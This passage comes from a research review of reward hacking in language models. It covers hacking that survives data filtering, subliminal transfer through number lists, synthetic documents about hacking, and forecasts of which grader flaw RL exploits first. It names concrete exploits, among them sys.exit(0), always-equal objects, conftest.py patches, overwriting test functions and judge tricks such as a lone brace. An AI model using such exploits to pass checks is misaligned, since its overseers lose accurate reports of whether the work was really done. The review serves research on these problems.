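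Missed hacks are an unlikely explanation. The final dataset had only 146 examples, and the manual check caught two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge had to decide what counted as a hack.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute the effect to reasoning the filter left in. Half of the retained responses mention the tests, 32% say they intend to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In one response, the model notices the faulty test for the smallest number and considers adding a condition to get around it, but then writes the correct function. With the system prompt deleted, such an example teaches the model to think about special-casing unprompted.

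A hypothetical calculation shows how fine-tuning on responses with honest endings could still increase hacking. Suppose the original model considers special-casing in 5% of its responses and does it in half of those, for a hacking rate of 2.5%. Fine-tuning raises the share of responses that consider special-casing to 32%, but the honest endings teach the model to go through with it in only 20% of them. The hacking rate is now 6.4%, even though the model rejects special-casing in 80% of the responses that consider it, up from 50%. If the original model had already considered special-casing in most of its responses, that share would have had little room to rise, and the honest endings would have reduced hacking overall.

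Results from other models fit this pattern. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's responses increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. But all the models hacked more than they did after fine-tuning with the system prompt left in. This comparison was meant to test whether the data carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could learn from. Other models responded too, so at least part of the effect seems to come from text that any model can learn from. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden signal may have added to it. The test also assumes that the other models had different starting weights from GPT-4o-mini, which outsiders can't verify.

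Training on honest responses with the prompt deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt left in. This comparison is less informative about how harmful the two kinds of data are, because a model trained with the prompt in place can learn to hack when told to, which makes it less likely to hack at other times. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted produced the most hacking of all.

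### Is this surprising?

Some readers of the post found the result unsurprising. One compared it to prompt self-distillation, an established technique in which a developer collects a model's responses under a carefully written prompt, then trains the model on them without the prompt so that it retains the prompt's effect. The prompt influences every response, including those that don't show the intended behavior, so removing the hacks removes only the most obvious part of its influence. Another reader noted that filtering also makes training differ from testing, because it removes hacking responses only from training.

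Azarbal and colleagues largely accept the first point. They don't find it very surprising that deleting such a prompt encourages hacking, but they are surprised that the effect persists when every example ends honestly. The objection is reasonable as a comment on novelty, but it makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on filtering. If we should have expected the prompt's influence to survive, we should also expect a filter for hacks to miss it in other datasets.

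The filter might also select unusual examples. If it discards the problems that are easiest to hack, the remaining ones may be those where the model talked about hacking because it couldn't do it. Sampling ten responses per problem mostly avoids this, because at an average hacking rate of 28%, few problems should produce ten hacks out of ten. Readers suggested two better tests of the proposed mechanism, training on the code without the reasoning and dropping every response that mentions passing the tests. If the reasoning is responsible, either change should shrink the effect considerably.

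The experiment also doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Azarbal and colleagues confirmed the mechanism only on this coding task, and they say it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming*, reports that the direction of the change in prompt is critical. Encouraging misbehavior during generation and removing the encouragement for training strongly induces misbehavior, while a suitable change in the other direction reduces it. A developer could accidentally make the harmful change by telling a teacher model to pass the tests at all costs and then leaving that instruction out of the student's data.

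### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could find the suspicious reasoning in Azarbal's data. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In a typical experiment, they use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those lists names the owl as its favourite animal more often.

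The effect depends on the two models sharing a starting model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, note that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and they also saw none between model families when they tested a different trait. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen on the first model's answers to unrelated questions. The second copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A model from another family, Nemotron, reached 9.5% after similar training, compared with 9.3% for its control.

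A short calculation shows why the starting model would matter. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, their outputs differ by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

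Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights to a first approximation, and usually moves it towards them. If the two models had different starting weights, Δ would no longer describe the difference between them and the argument would fail. The calculation doesn't show how much of the trait will transfer, which depends on the data and the training method.

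Dubiński and colleagues have shown subliminal transfer of reward hacking. They used a chess environment in which Qwen3.6-27B plays an engine and can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. To make a teacher that cheats, they searched for a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The steered teacher tried to hack in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them. They then had it continue lists of integers and kept 100,000 outputs that contained only numbers and separators.

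Three students trained on these numbers hacked in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of 64 games each, and won 43.2% on average. The original model hacked in 10.9% of its games. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered with random vectors of the same strength, hacked in at most 7.3% of theirs. These controls show that the effect didn't come merely from training on lists of numbers or on the output of a disturbed model. The exact rates are uncertain with only 64 games per student, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

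The set-up still differs considerably from ordinary distillation, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the token it chose. This made a large difference for other traits. A student partly learned an arbitrary mathematical function from the probabilities but failed to learn it from sampled text. A backdoor that made the model answer in French after a female name transferred through sampled text, but it took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. Letter counting needed only 11,000 sampled answers, perhaps because the student could already do it to some extent. The original Qwen model already cheated at chess occasionally, so its hacking might also transfer through sampled text, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also measures hacking only in the chess environment for which the researchers had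 optimised the teacher.

The training method may matter as much as the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, and *Beyond Owls* used LoRA to train all its students. The French backdoor appeared in 23.5% of relevant responses when the researchers confined LoRA's added weights to the attention layers, but in no more than 1% when weights of the same rank covered the other layers as well. These results therefore can't show how much hacking would transfer if a developer trained all of a student's weights.

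A student model can acquire a teacher's trait without seeing any of the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model scored the student's own responses during GRPO, and the judge's trait passed to the student through the scores. Transfer was not detectable when the judge and student had different underlying models. Filtering the fine-tuning data would not prevent this kind of transfer.

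### When filtered data is clean

In Countdown-Code, removing the hacks from the SFT data kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from hacking at any point during RL. The teacher was o4-mini, which does hack in other settings. In the low-harm study, before any fine-tuning, it successfully hacked more than half of the tasks that required serious harm and the evasion of oversight. So, at least on Countdown-Code, a student can learn from the honest work of a teacher that hacks elsewhere without starting to hack.

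Several features of Countdown-Code made a clean result more likely. The researchers could compute the true reward exactly, so the filter removed every hack. The prompt did not encourage cheating, and o4-mini cheated only when it couldn't find a solution, so the summaries that came with correct solutions were unlikely to discuss the checking function. The teacher and student also came from different companies, which should block subliminal transfer if that needs a shared starting model.

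Other datasets may lack these protections. Developers often have only a judge's opinion of whether a solution is a hack, and a reasoning model's full reasoning can contain many abandoned ideas. A developer might also train a model with RL, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on its best answers. Because both models would share a starting point, some of any tendency to hack that the first learned from RL could pass to the second, even if the answers contained no hacks.

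Reading the data more carefully catches only problems that are visible in the text. A reader could remove reasoning about how to get around a test, but wouldn't find anything wrong with a list of integers. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, suggest looking at the training gradients instead. They found that the gradients from such data correlated with the steering vector that produced the teacher's trait. The approach is promising, but an auditor normally wouldn't know which vector to look for.

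Whether a filtered dataset is clean depends on the student model as well as the examples, so the most direct check is to train the student on it. One copy of the student would learn from the filtered answers of a teacher that hacks, and another from the answers of an otherwise identical teacher that doesn't. Both would then go through the same RL. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher but did not run RL after the fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues did run RL, but all their data came from the same teacher.

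## Training on documents about reward hacking

The fine-tuning data described so far consists of model outputs that a student model is trained to imitate. Pre-training text may describe hacking, but very little of it shows an assistant gaming a grader. If hacking originates in pre-training, text that only describes hacking should affect what a model does under RL.

Few groups can afford to pre-train one model with documents about reward hacking and another without them, so most use synthetic document fine-tuning. The experimenter writes down a few facts, and a language model turns them into thousands of articles, blog posts and reports. The model being studied then trains on these documents as it would in pre-training, by predicting each token, and usually learns to act as an assistant afterwards. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent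 Coding Systems*, started from seven facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 50 kinds of document for each fact and ten ideas for each kind, then made 20 passes through the resulting outlines, writing new documents each time. The final collection had 49,152 documents.

Documents about reward hacking can teach a model an exploit, which makes the hack possible. For instance, a model can learn that a Python program can end a test run with a success code before any check has failed. The documents can also give the model a belief about how models like it behave, such as that Claude always games its reward. "Belief" here means only that the model answers and acts as though the claim were true. Such a belief might make hacking more likely, because a model that predicts what an AI assistant would write next can draw on anything in its training data about AI assistants. Researchers call this out-of-context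 reasoning, since the claim that influences the answer isn't in the prompt.

### Documents about a model that hacks

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an Anthropic experiment published in January 2025, focused on beliefs about hacking. Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about Claude that discuss hacking without demonstrating it. In one set, Claude hacks whenever it can, Anthropic's RL environments are full of loopholes, and hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants earns the most reward.

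The pro-hacking and anti-hacking sets use words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so any difference in behaviour between models trained on them probably comes from what the documents claim about Claude. The pro-hacking set is larger, at 149.9 million tokens compared with 92.3 million, but most of the change in behaviour came within the first 59 million tokens of training.

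The main test used office-style tasks with slightly leading instructions. In one, the model must write a highly persuasive review of a phone, and it counts as hacking if it exaggerates the phone's features or plays down reported problems. Another model judges each response. An honest answer could meet some of the criteria, such as whether a description of an artwork uses pretentious language, so part of the starting rate may not be hacking. The table gives results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a separate Haiku model. Both had only been pre-trained, so the prompt included examples of well-behaved answers to show them the format.

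| Measure | Model | No documents | Anti-hacking documents | Pro-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | XL | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | XL | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The effect on hacking was inconsistent across the series. The pro-hacking documents didn't increase hacking in the second-largest model, L, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. The anti-hacking documents didn't reduce it in the smallest, S, perhaps because 10–15% of that model's responses were unrelated to the request or drifted off topic. Reasoning about reward followed a clearer pattern, increasing more in larger models. It also rose a little after the anti-hacking documents, some of which argue that honest work is the best way to maximise reward.

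Hu and colleagues also tested a more blatant exploit. They gave the Haiku models simple Python problems and the code that would grade their answers. A solution could overwrite the test function, and comments in the grading code pointed this out. The models had first gone through a short round of RL that rewarded only correct formatting. The model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.01% for the one trained on anti-hacking documents and 0.02% for the one trained on neither. Only the pro-hacking model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

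A user would never notice a rate this low, but training on the documents could still make a model attempt an exploit often enough for RL to reinforce it. Qwen3-4B also started at 0.09% and was regularly overwriting tests within 100 steps, whereas a rate of 0.02% would give only about one attempt every 20 steps at 256 rollouts per step. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is loose, because the prompt for Haiku pointed out the flaw and only a third of Haiku's attempts worked.

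### What later training removed

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training, either SFT on ordinary conversations or RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every version reduced test overwriting to zero or to a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The increase in deception also disappeared in all but one version of the RL. In that version, 1.5% of responses still contained deceptive reasoning, compared with 0.1% without the documents. On the office-style tasks, the pro-hacking model still hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of these differences could be noise.

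More of the documents' influence remained after RL than after SFT. Hu and colleagues suggest that SFT replaces the model's habits with answers from outside, whereas RL builds on answers the model already gives, which fits the earlier argument about sampling. They tested SFT and RL separately, and expect a real pipeline, which uses both in turn, to remove more of the influence.

A smaller follow-up experiment comes closest to testing for a hacking prior. After the document training, Hu and colleagues used SFT to teach the models only to be helpful, and all of them then reasoned about reward very rarely. They then trained the models with RL against a grader that accepted both the intended solution and any hack that technically met the request. Hacking increased in every model, including the one that had seen no documents, but the models trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward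 substantially more often than the others.

The documents therefore had an effect that SFT hid and RL brought back. But the difference Hu and colleagues describe is in the model's reasoning. They don't claim that the model hacked sooner or more often, which a hacking prior, as defined earlier, would cause. Reasoning about reward is also an unreliable sign of hacking. In the Meta study, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to hack, but a judge found that their reasoning concealed almost all of the hacks.

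Training on the documents also made the models less capable. They earned less reward during RL for helpfulness and wrote fewer correct Python functions. This matters for any experiment that then uses RL on hard problems, because a weaker model earns less reward by solving them and may turn to an exploit sooner for that reason alone. The anti-hacking set is a reasonable control because its documents are also synthetic, but most later experiments have no equivalent.

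### Documents about particular exploits

Later work has focused on knowledge of specific exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic established this approach in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), using three ways to fool pytest, a common program for running Python tests.

- The solution calls sys.exit(0), which ends the run with a success code before any check can fail.
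- The solution returns an object that reports itself equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds.
- The submission includes a file called conftest.py, which pytest loads automatically, and which changes failures to passes in the report.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model descriptions of exploits, either in the system prompt or in synthetic documents, and then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to hack, and they mainly studied the wider misbehavior that followed. The result is evidence that RL can turn knowledge of an exploit into regular use of it. It doesn't show whether the model would have found the exploits without the descriptions, and outsiders can't examine the model or the tasks.

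In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They generated about 70,000 documents describing the three exploits and trained four models on them for two epochs, or about 150 million tokens. The two Olmo 3 models had not yet had any post-training, but for the two GPT-OSS models the researchers had to use versions that OpenAI had already post-trained. They then trained all four on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples, followed by RL on competitive programming problems chosen so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

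Training on the documents had added knowledge of the exploits before RL. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on coding problems with no description of the hacks, the trained models used them extremely rarely, and the original models never used them.

Golechha and colleagues then ran RL with two random seeds per model and no hints in the prompt. They also ran RL with hints but without the documents. Because of a configuration mistake, they also ran it with both hints and documents.

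| Model | Hints only | Documents only | Documents and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Learns to hack | Learns to hack | Learns to hack |
| Olmo 3 32B | Learns to hack | Learns to hack | Learns to hack |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Learns to hack | Does not | Learns to hack |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Learns to hack, but not reliably | Does not | Learns to hack |

An audit of the Olmo models before RL would have found that they knew about the exploits but almost never used them. RL without hints still made hacking common, but Golechha and colleagues had to sample more responses per problem than in the runs with hints, and let each update raise the probability of an unlikely token further. Both changes help a rare behaviour to spread, so the starting rates were probably close to the lowest from which RL could make hacking common.

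The GPT-OSS models learned to hack when the prompt contained hints, so they could carry out the exploits and RL could reinforce them. Without hints, they probably tried the exploits too rarely for RL to reinforce them. The order of training may be one reason. The Olmo models were trained on the documents before they learned to be assistants, while the GPT-OSS models were trained on them afterwards, when OpenAI's post-training may already have fixed how they approached coding problems. The GPT-OSS models may also have solved enough problems honestly to make hacking less of an advantage. They can't be resistant to hacking in general, since GPT-OSS 20B readily used new exploits unprompted after EleutherAI fine-tuned it on a few hundred examples of hacking. Demonstrations of hacking seem to change this model's behaviour much more readily than descriptions of it, though the exploits in the two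 studies differed.

The Olmo experiments don't establish that the documents caused the hacking. Golechha and colleagues turned the exploits off in the control runs, which is the right control for studying misalignment, but they did not include runs with working exploits and neither documents nor hints. An Olmo model might have discovered sys.exit(0) without either, just as Qwen3-4B discovered that it could overwrite its tests.

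### The same RL without the documents

The Meta study includes a control of this kind, though for another purpose. Hu and colleagues trained four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 14B) on documents about the same three exploits. They then trained the models on 50,000 ordinary conversations, filtered to exclude any that mentioned reward hacking or the exploits. Finally, they ran 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems, with a prompt that didn't mention hacking. They counted a solution as a hack only if it contained one of the exploits, passed the flawed grader and failed a stricter one.

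All four models learned to hack, but not with the same exploit. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the test run early, and the larger Qwen model mostly used conftest.py. The smaller Qwen model also ended the run early, but it picked up the exploit later in training and used it less often. The documents covered all three exploits, so the choice must have come from the models themselves or from chance early in training. A Llama model from the same 8-billion-parameter family never learned to hack in Countdown-Code, even after SFT on contaminated demonstrations. The difference may be that the problems here were much harder, so honest solutions earned little reward.

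Hu and colleagues tested whether hacking spreads between models that work together. They gave a second model three to ten solutions that the first had written for other problems and that had passed the flawed grader, then checked whether the second model's own solutions contained hacks. Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions when given ten solutions from the larger Qwen model. They then repeated the test with versions of the Qwen and Gemma models that had gone through only RL or only document training. None of the 14 second models hacked when given solutions from the RL-only versions, and the highest rate with solutions from the documents-only versions was 2.1%.

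These figures measure how far hacking spread, so they are only indirect evidence of how often the first model hacked. A more informative detail is that the RL-only versions passed even the flawed grader so rarely that Hu and colleagues had to give them extra attempts to collect enough solutions. Any of the three exploits can get past that grader on any problem, so a model that had learned one would have passed regularly. RL alone had apparently not taught these two models to hack, but the same kind of RL after document training had.

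The documents-only versions also rarely passed. They passed a few problems by hacking, which suggests that the documents had given them a small propensity to hack, as in the UK experiment. However, a rate of 2.1% is only three or four of the 163 test problems, and showing only solutions that passed would have made hacks look more common than they were. The control also can't separate the effect of the exploits in the documents from the effect of training on tens of thousands of extra documents, because no version trained on documents about something else.

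*Shallow Beliefs* also compares RL on Llama-3.3-70B with and without training on the documents that present hacking as acceptable. The prompt described the exploits to both versions, but the version trained on the documents learned faster and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the original model's slower learning. The documents may have helped by presenting hacking favourably, or simply by making the exploits more familiar.

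Familiarity could matter in the other experiments too. Researchers at Meta gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B two-option questions about the exploits, and it correctly identified them as reward hacks before RL and without having trained on the documents. If a model already recognises an exploit when asked, the documents may work mainly by making it more likely to produce that exploit without being asked. The mention rates in the UK experiment fit this explanation, because a model can know about conftest.py without mentioning it when asked a general question. This explanation would also mean that ordinary pre-training had already supplied much of the knowledge.

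### Documents that condemn hacking or deny the facts

The Meta documents consistently describe the exploits as misaligned behaviour, but all four models learned to use them. A description of an exploit seems to be useful to a model during RL with a flawed grader, even if the surrounding text is disapproving.

An informal experiment from 2026 added warnings to the beginning and end of each of the UK documents, marking it as false. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on either the original or the marked documents, then went through RL on 93 coding problems with incorrect tests and no hints about hacking. Both versions of the documents taught the model about the exploits. The model trained on neither version did not hack in either of its two RL runs. Training on the documents led to more hacking, and the warnings made no clear difference, though the rates varied a lot between the two runs in each group.

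The documents described ending the program early and returning an object equal to everything, but the model unexpectedly hacked mostly by building a table of the expected outputs and looking up the answers. In one response, the model reasoned that overriding Python's built-in methods was unnecessary because the grader checked only the returned values. Learning about the two exploits can't directly explain why the model used a different one. The documents may have taught it something more general, such as that a program can pass a grader without solving the problem. The Qwen models in the Meta study also hard-coded test answers, although the documents in that study had not described doing so.

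The prompt's five-sentence limit on reasoning could also explain the informal result. The model not trained on documents kept exceeding the limit and spent most of its RL learning to be brief, which left less time to discover hacks. The models trained on documents followed the limit better from the start. An instruction-tuning stage for every group would have made the comparison fairer. Two runs per group are also too few to detect anything but a large effect of the warnings.

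These results are compatible with the earlier Anthropic experiment, in which opposite claims about Claude changed its behaviour in opposite directions. Most of that experiment measured behaviour without rewarding hacking, so the models' beliefs could affect it. When a grader accepts an exploit on every problem and honest solutions are rare, the reward can outweigh whatever the documents said about whether hacking is good. In the one Anthropic test that rewarded hacking, the models all hacked more, and the effect of the documents was visible in their reasoning.

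### How much of the training text the documents make up

All of these experiments use far more text about hacking than a model would normally encounter in one place. In the UK experiment, the documents made up the entire training stage, whereas 150 million tokens would be about 0.0025% of the 5.9 trillion that Olmo 3's developers report for pre-training. The documents also come at the end of pre-training or after it, repeat the same few facts, and are mixed with little other text. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that this makes the facts artificially prominent.

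Mixing the documents with ordinary text can test how much this matters, and MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several mixtures. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, they chose a mixture with 99% ordinary text for one set of documents because it caused little misalignment before RL but strong misalignment afterwards. That later misalignment came from learning to hack, so the model presumably still learned to hack when the documents were only 1% of the mixture.

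*Shallow Beliefs* also reports trials with 90% and 99% ordinary text. At 99%, the mixture contained only about 1,500 synthetic documents, but the model's misalignment score before RL was still higher than the original's. With the standard 50% mixture, most of the increase in this score came from a single scenario about disabling a monitoring system. The trials measured misalignment and did not test whether fewer documents would slow the onset of hacking.

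The fraction h / (h + c), used earlier for contaminated demonstrations, suggests that dilution with other text should weaken a model's knowledge of how to hack less than its belief that AI assistants always hack. Ordinary text about cooking or history doesn't contradict the fact that sys.exit(0) can end a test run early, and real Python manuals support it, so c stays close to zero however much other text there is. A model may still need to see a rare fact many times to remember it. Other text about AI assistants, however, can contradict the claim that they always hack. Nobody has tested this prediction for reward hacking, but an experimenter could do so by separately varying the documents that describe hacks and the documents that claim AI assistants always hack.

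The most realistic evidence on belief comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model's training data included synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, which made up about 1% of the text. A second model's data included the same amount of synthetic text about AI systems that behave well. A third model had no added documents, and a fourth trained on data with most discussion of AI removed.

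They measured how often each model chose the worse of two actions in short scenarios about matters such as deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents were based on one set of these scenarios, and the other set had no matching documents.

| Pre-training data | Worse action, scenarios with matching documents | Worse action, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
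| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The results suggest that ordinary web text about AI influences what a base model predicts an AI assistant will do, because removing that text lowered the rate in both sets of scenarios. Adding stories of bad behaviour had a much weaker effect. It raised the rate by six points on scenarios for which the model had seen nearly 2,800 matching documents each, and not at all on new ones. These scenarios don't measure reward hacking on real tasks, so the results bear on hacking only by analogy. If documents about hacking worked in the same way, they might mainly affect situations close to those they describe.

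After identical SFT and DPO, the model with added stories of bad behaviour chose the worse action less often than the model with ordinary data. A tendency in the base model can therefore shrink or reverse before RL begins. The benefit of the good examples lasted better. When the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with those examples chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues did not run RL with automatic graders, and they did only one pre-training run for each kind of data.

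Even a 1% share here was more than five billion tokens, over 30 times the size of Anthropic's pro-hacking set. In further runs, Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of the synthetic documents only in roughly the last 1% of training. This changed the base model's choices more than spreading about ten times as many tokens throughout training. Real text about reward hacking is scattered throughout pre-training, but the hacking experiments put all their documents at the end, so they probably overstate the effect of a given amount of text even when the total is realistic.

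## Predicting and testing for hacking before reinforcement learning starts

A model fine-tuned on a few hacks, or trained on documents about them, may almost never hack until RL begins. Before a long run, a developer would like to know which exploit the model will find, roughly when, and whether the earlier training data is responsible. Two studies from late 2026 try to forecast which exploit comes first and when hacking becomes dominant. Their findings seem to conflict on how much a model's initial hacking rate matters, mainly because they compare different things.

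### Which flaw in a judge the model exploits first

A language model that grades answers can have several flaws, and testing the grader alone doesn't show which ones another model will exploit. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict this from exposure, the expected number of rewarded hacks per training step. They used 14 kinds of trick, such as answering with only a brace, a fake system message, or the words "Thought process:". Thirteen came from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders for mathematics. In that study's RL runs, a model had discovered two of them, empty symbols and gibberish, without help.

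Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepts a trick by submitting an example of it as the answer to 471 problems. How often a judge accepted the trick had little to do with its accuracy on ordinary answers. R1-Distill-Verifier, a model trained as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% but accepted a lone brace as the answer to 63% of the problems. The model its developers started from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted the brace on only 13%.

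The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so exposure would stay below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the rate by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of them replaced by tricks. They made three versions of the model, and each trick made up 0.3% of the data for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, regardless of whether the judges accepted it. They then sampled 4,000 responses from each version on hard problems and 4,000 on easy ones to measure its propensity to use each trick.

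The study has 36 main runs of 300 steps each. Twenty-four cover every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three versions of the model. Nine use three other judges on hard problems, and three are controls that start from a model fine-tuned without tricks. A trick counted as exploited once the share of test answers in which it fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

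Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure (how often the model used it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it) came first. The trick the judge accepted most often came first in six of these runs, and the trick the model used most often came first in two. In five runs, the trick that came first led on neither measure, and only exposure ranked it first. The 12 runs start from three fine-tuned models, so they aren't 12 independent confirmations. Acceptance alone also predicts which tricks a run will exploit at all nearly as well as exposure does. With the four original judges, a randomly chosen exploited trick outranked an unexploited one 97.4% of the time by exposure and 93.7% of the time by acceptance.

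The tricks together made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than a developer would let through by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs, two for each of three pairs of tricks, starting from models fine-tuned on only one pair, at 3% to 3.8% of the 2,000 examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one trick and either acceptance or propensity favoured the other.

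| Judge | Trick | Examples | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Boast of advanced analysis | 40 | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Both runs |
| | Empty claim of proof | 20 | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lone brace | 40 | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Both runs |
| | "Thought process:" | 20 | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | – |
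| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Empty claim of proof | 36 | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Both runs |
| | Fake system message | 40 | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | – |

The trick with the higher exposure won every time, in one pair after only 36 examples. Fine-tuning also reproduced the tricks' shares of the data fairly well, as the fraction h / (h + c) predicts, although tricks that made up 1% of the data appeared in only 0.4% to 0.7% of responses. These runs are better evidence than the main ones, because each started from its own fine-tuned model and the researchers recorded every forecast in advance. However, they trained only models with a clear forecast, and replaced another pair whose ranking was too uncertain. The six wins are therefore weak evidence about exploits with nearly equal exposure.

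The three control runs led to no exploitation, so seeding clearly matters, but the effect of the dose is less certain. Among the seeded runs with the four original judges, the researchers checked 112 combinations of run and trick at each dose. They found no exploitation at 0.3%, two cases at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. A test that reshuffled the tricks among the doses gave p = 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The test had little power because all nine cases involved the same four tricks, and even the most lopsided result possible would have given p = 0.017. Countdown-Code also suggests that the dose matters. In all three small models for which Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks, hacking rose most slowly at the lowest share, 5%.

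Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues had 12 pairs of runs that shared a judge and a starting model but differed in problem difficulty. A trick took over on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Predicting from exposure alone would have produced false alarms on the easy problems, where some tricks with exposures of up to 9.4 didn't spread. On the hard problems, exposures as low as 1.92 led to exploitation.

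As explained earlier, a trick gains little when the judge already accepts most of the other answers in its group. To allow for this, Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that replaces the acceptance rate a with

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all the starting model's answers that the judge accepts. With this score, an exploited trick outranked an unexploited one 99.3% of the time. The hard and easy problems also differed in where they came from, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

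Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In four of the six two-trick runs, the trick that lost at first had the higher acceptance rate, and in three of those runs it had replaced the early winner by step 300. Once most responses in a group use the same trick, the group's average reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, and only a trick that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Blocking the predicted exploit may also delay hacking only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two of the main runs with a rule that blocked the winning trick, another trick took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

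### When hacking takes over

The simplest forecast about timing is that hacking will take over sooner in a model that hacks more often at the start. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Jessica Li, tested this with an artificial hack. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward it was never told about whenever a story contained a certain word. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps.

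| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before RL | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

More common words clearly took over sooner. The order of the rarest three is less certain, because the percentages are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe and that rarity only slows it down. The experiment supports this for rates of about one in 600, but it didn't test exploits anywhere near as rare as one in 100,000, which a typical run might never sample.

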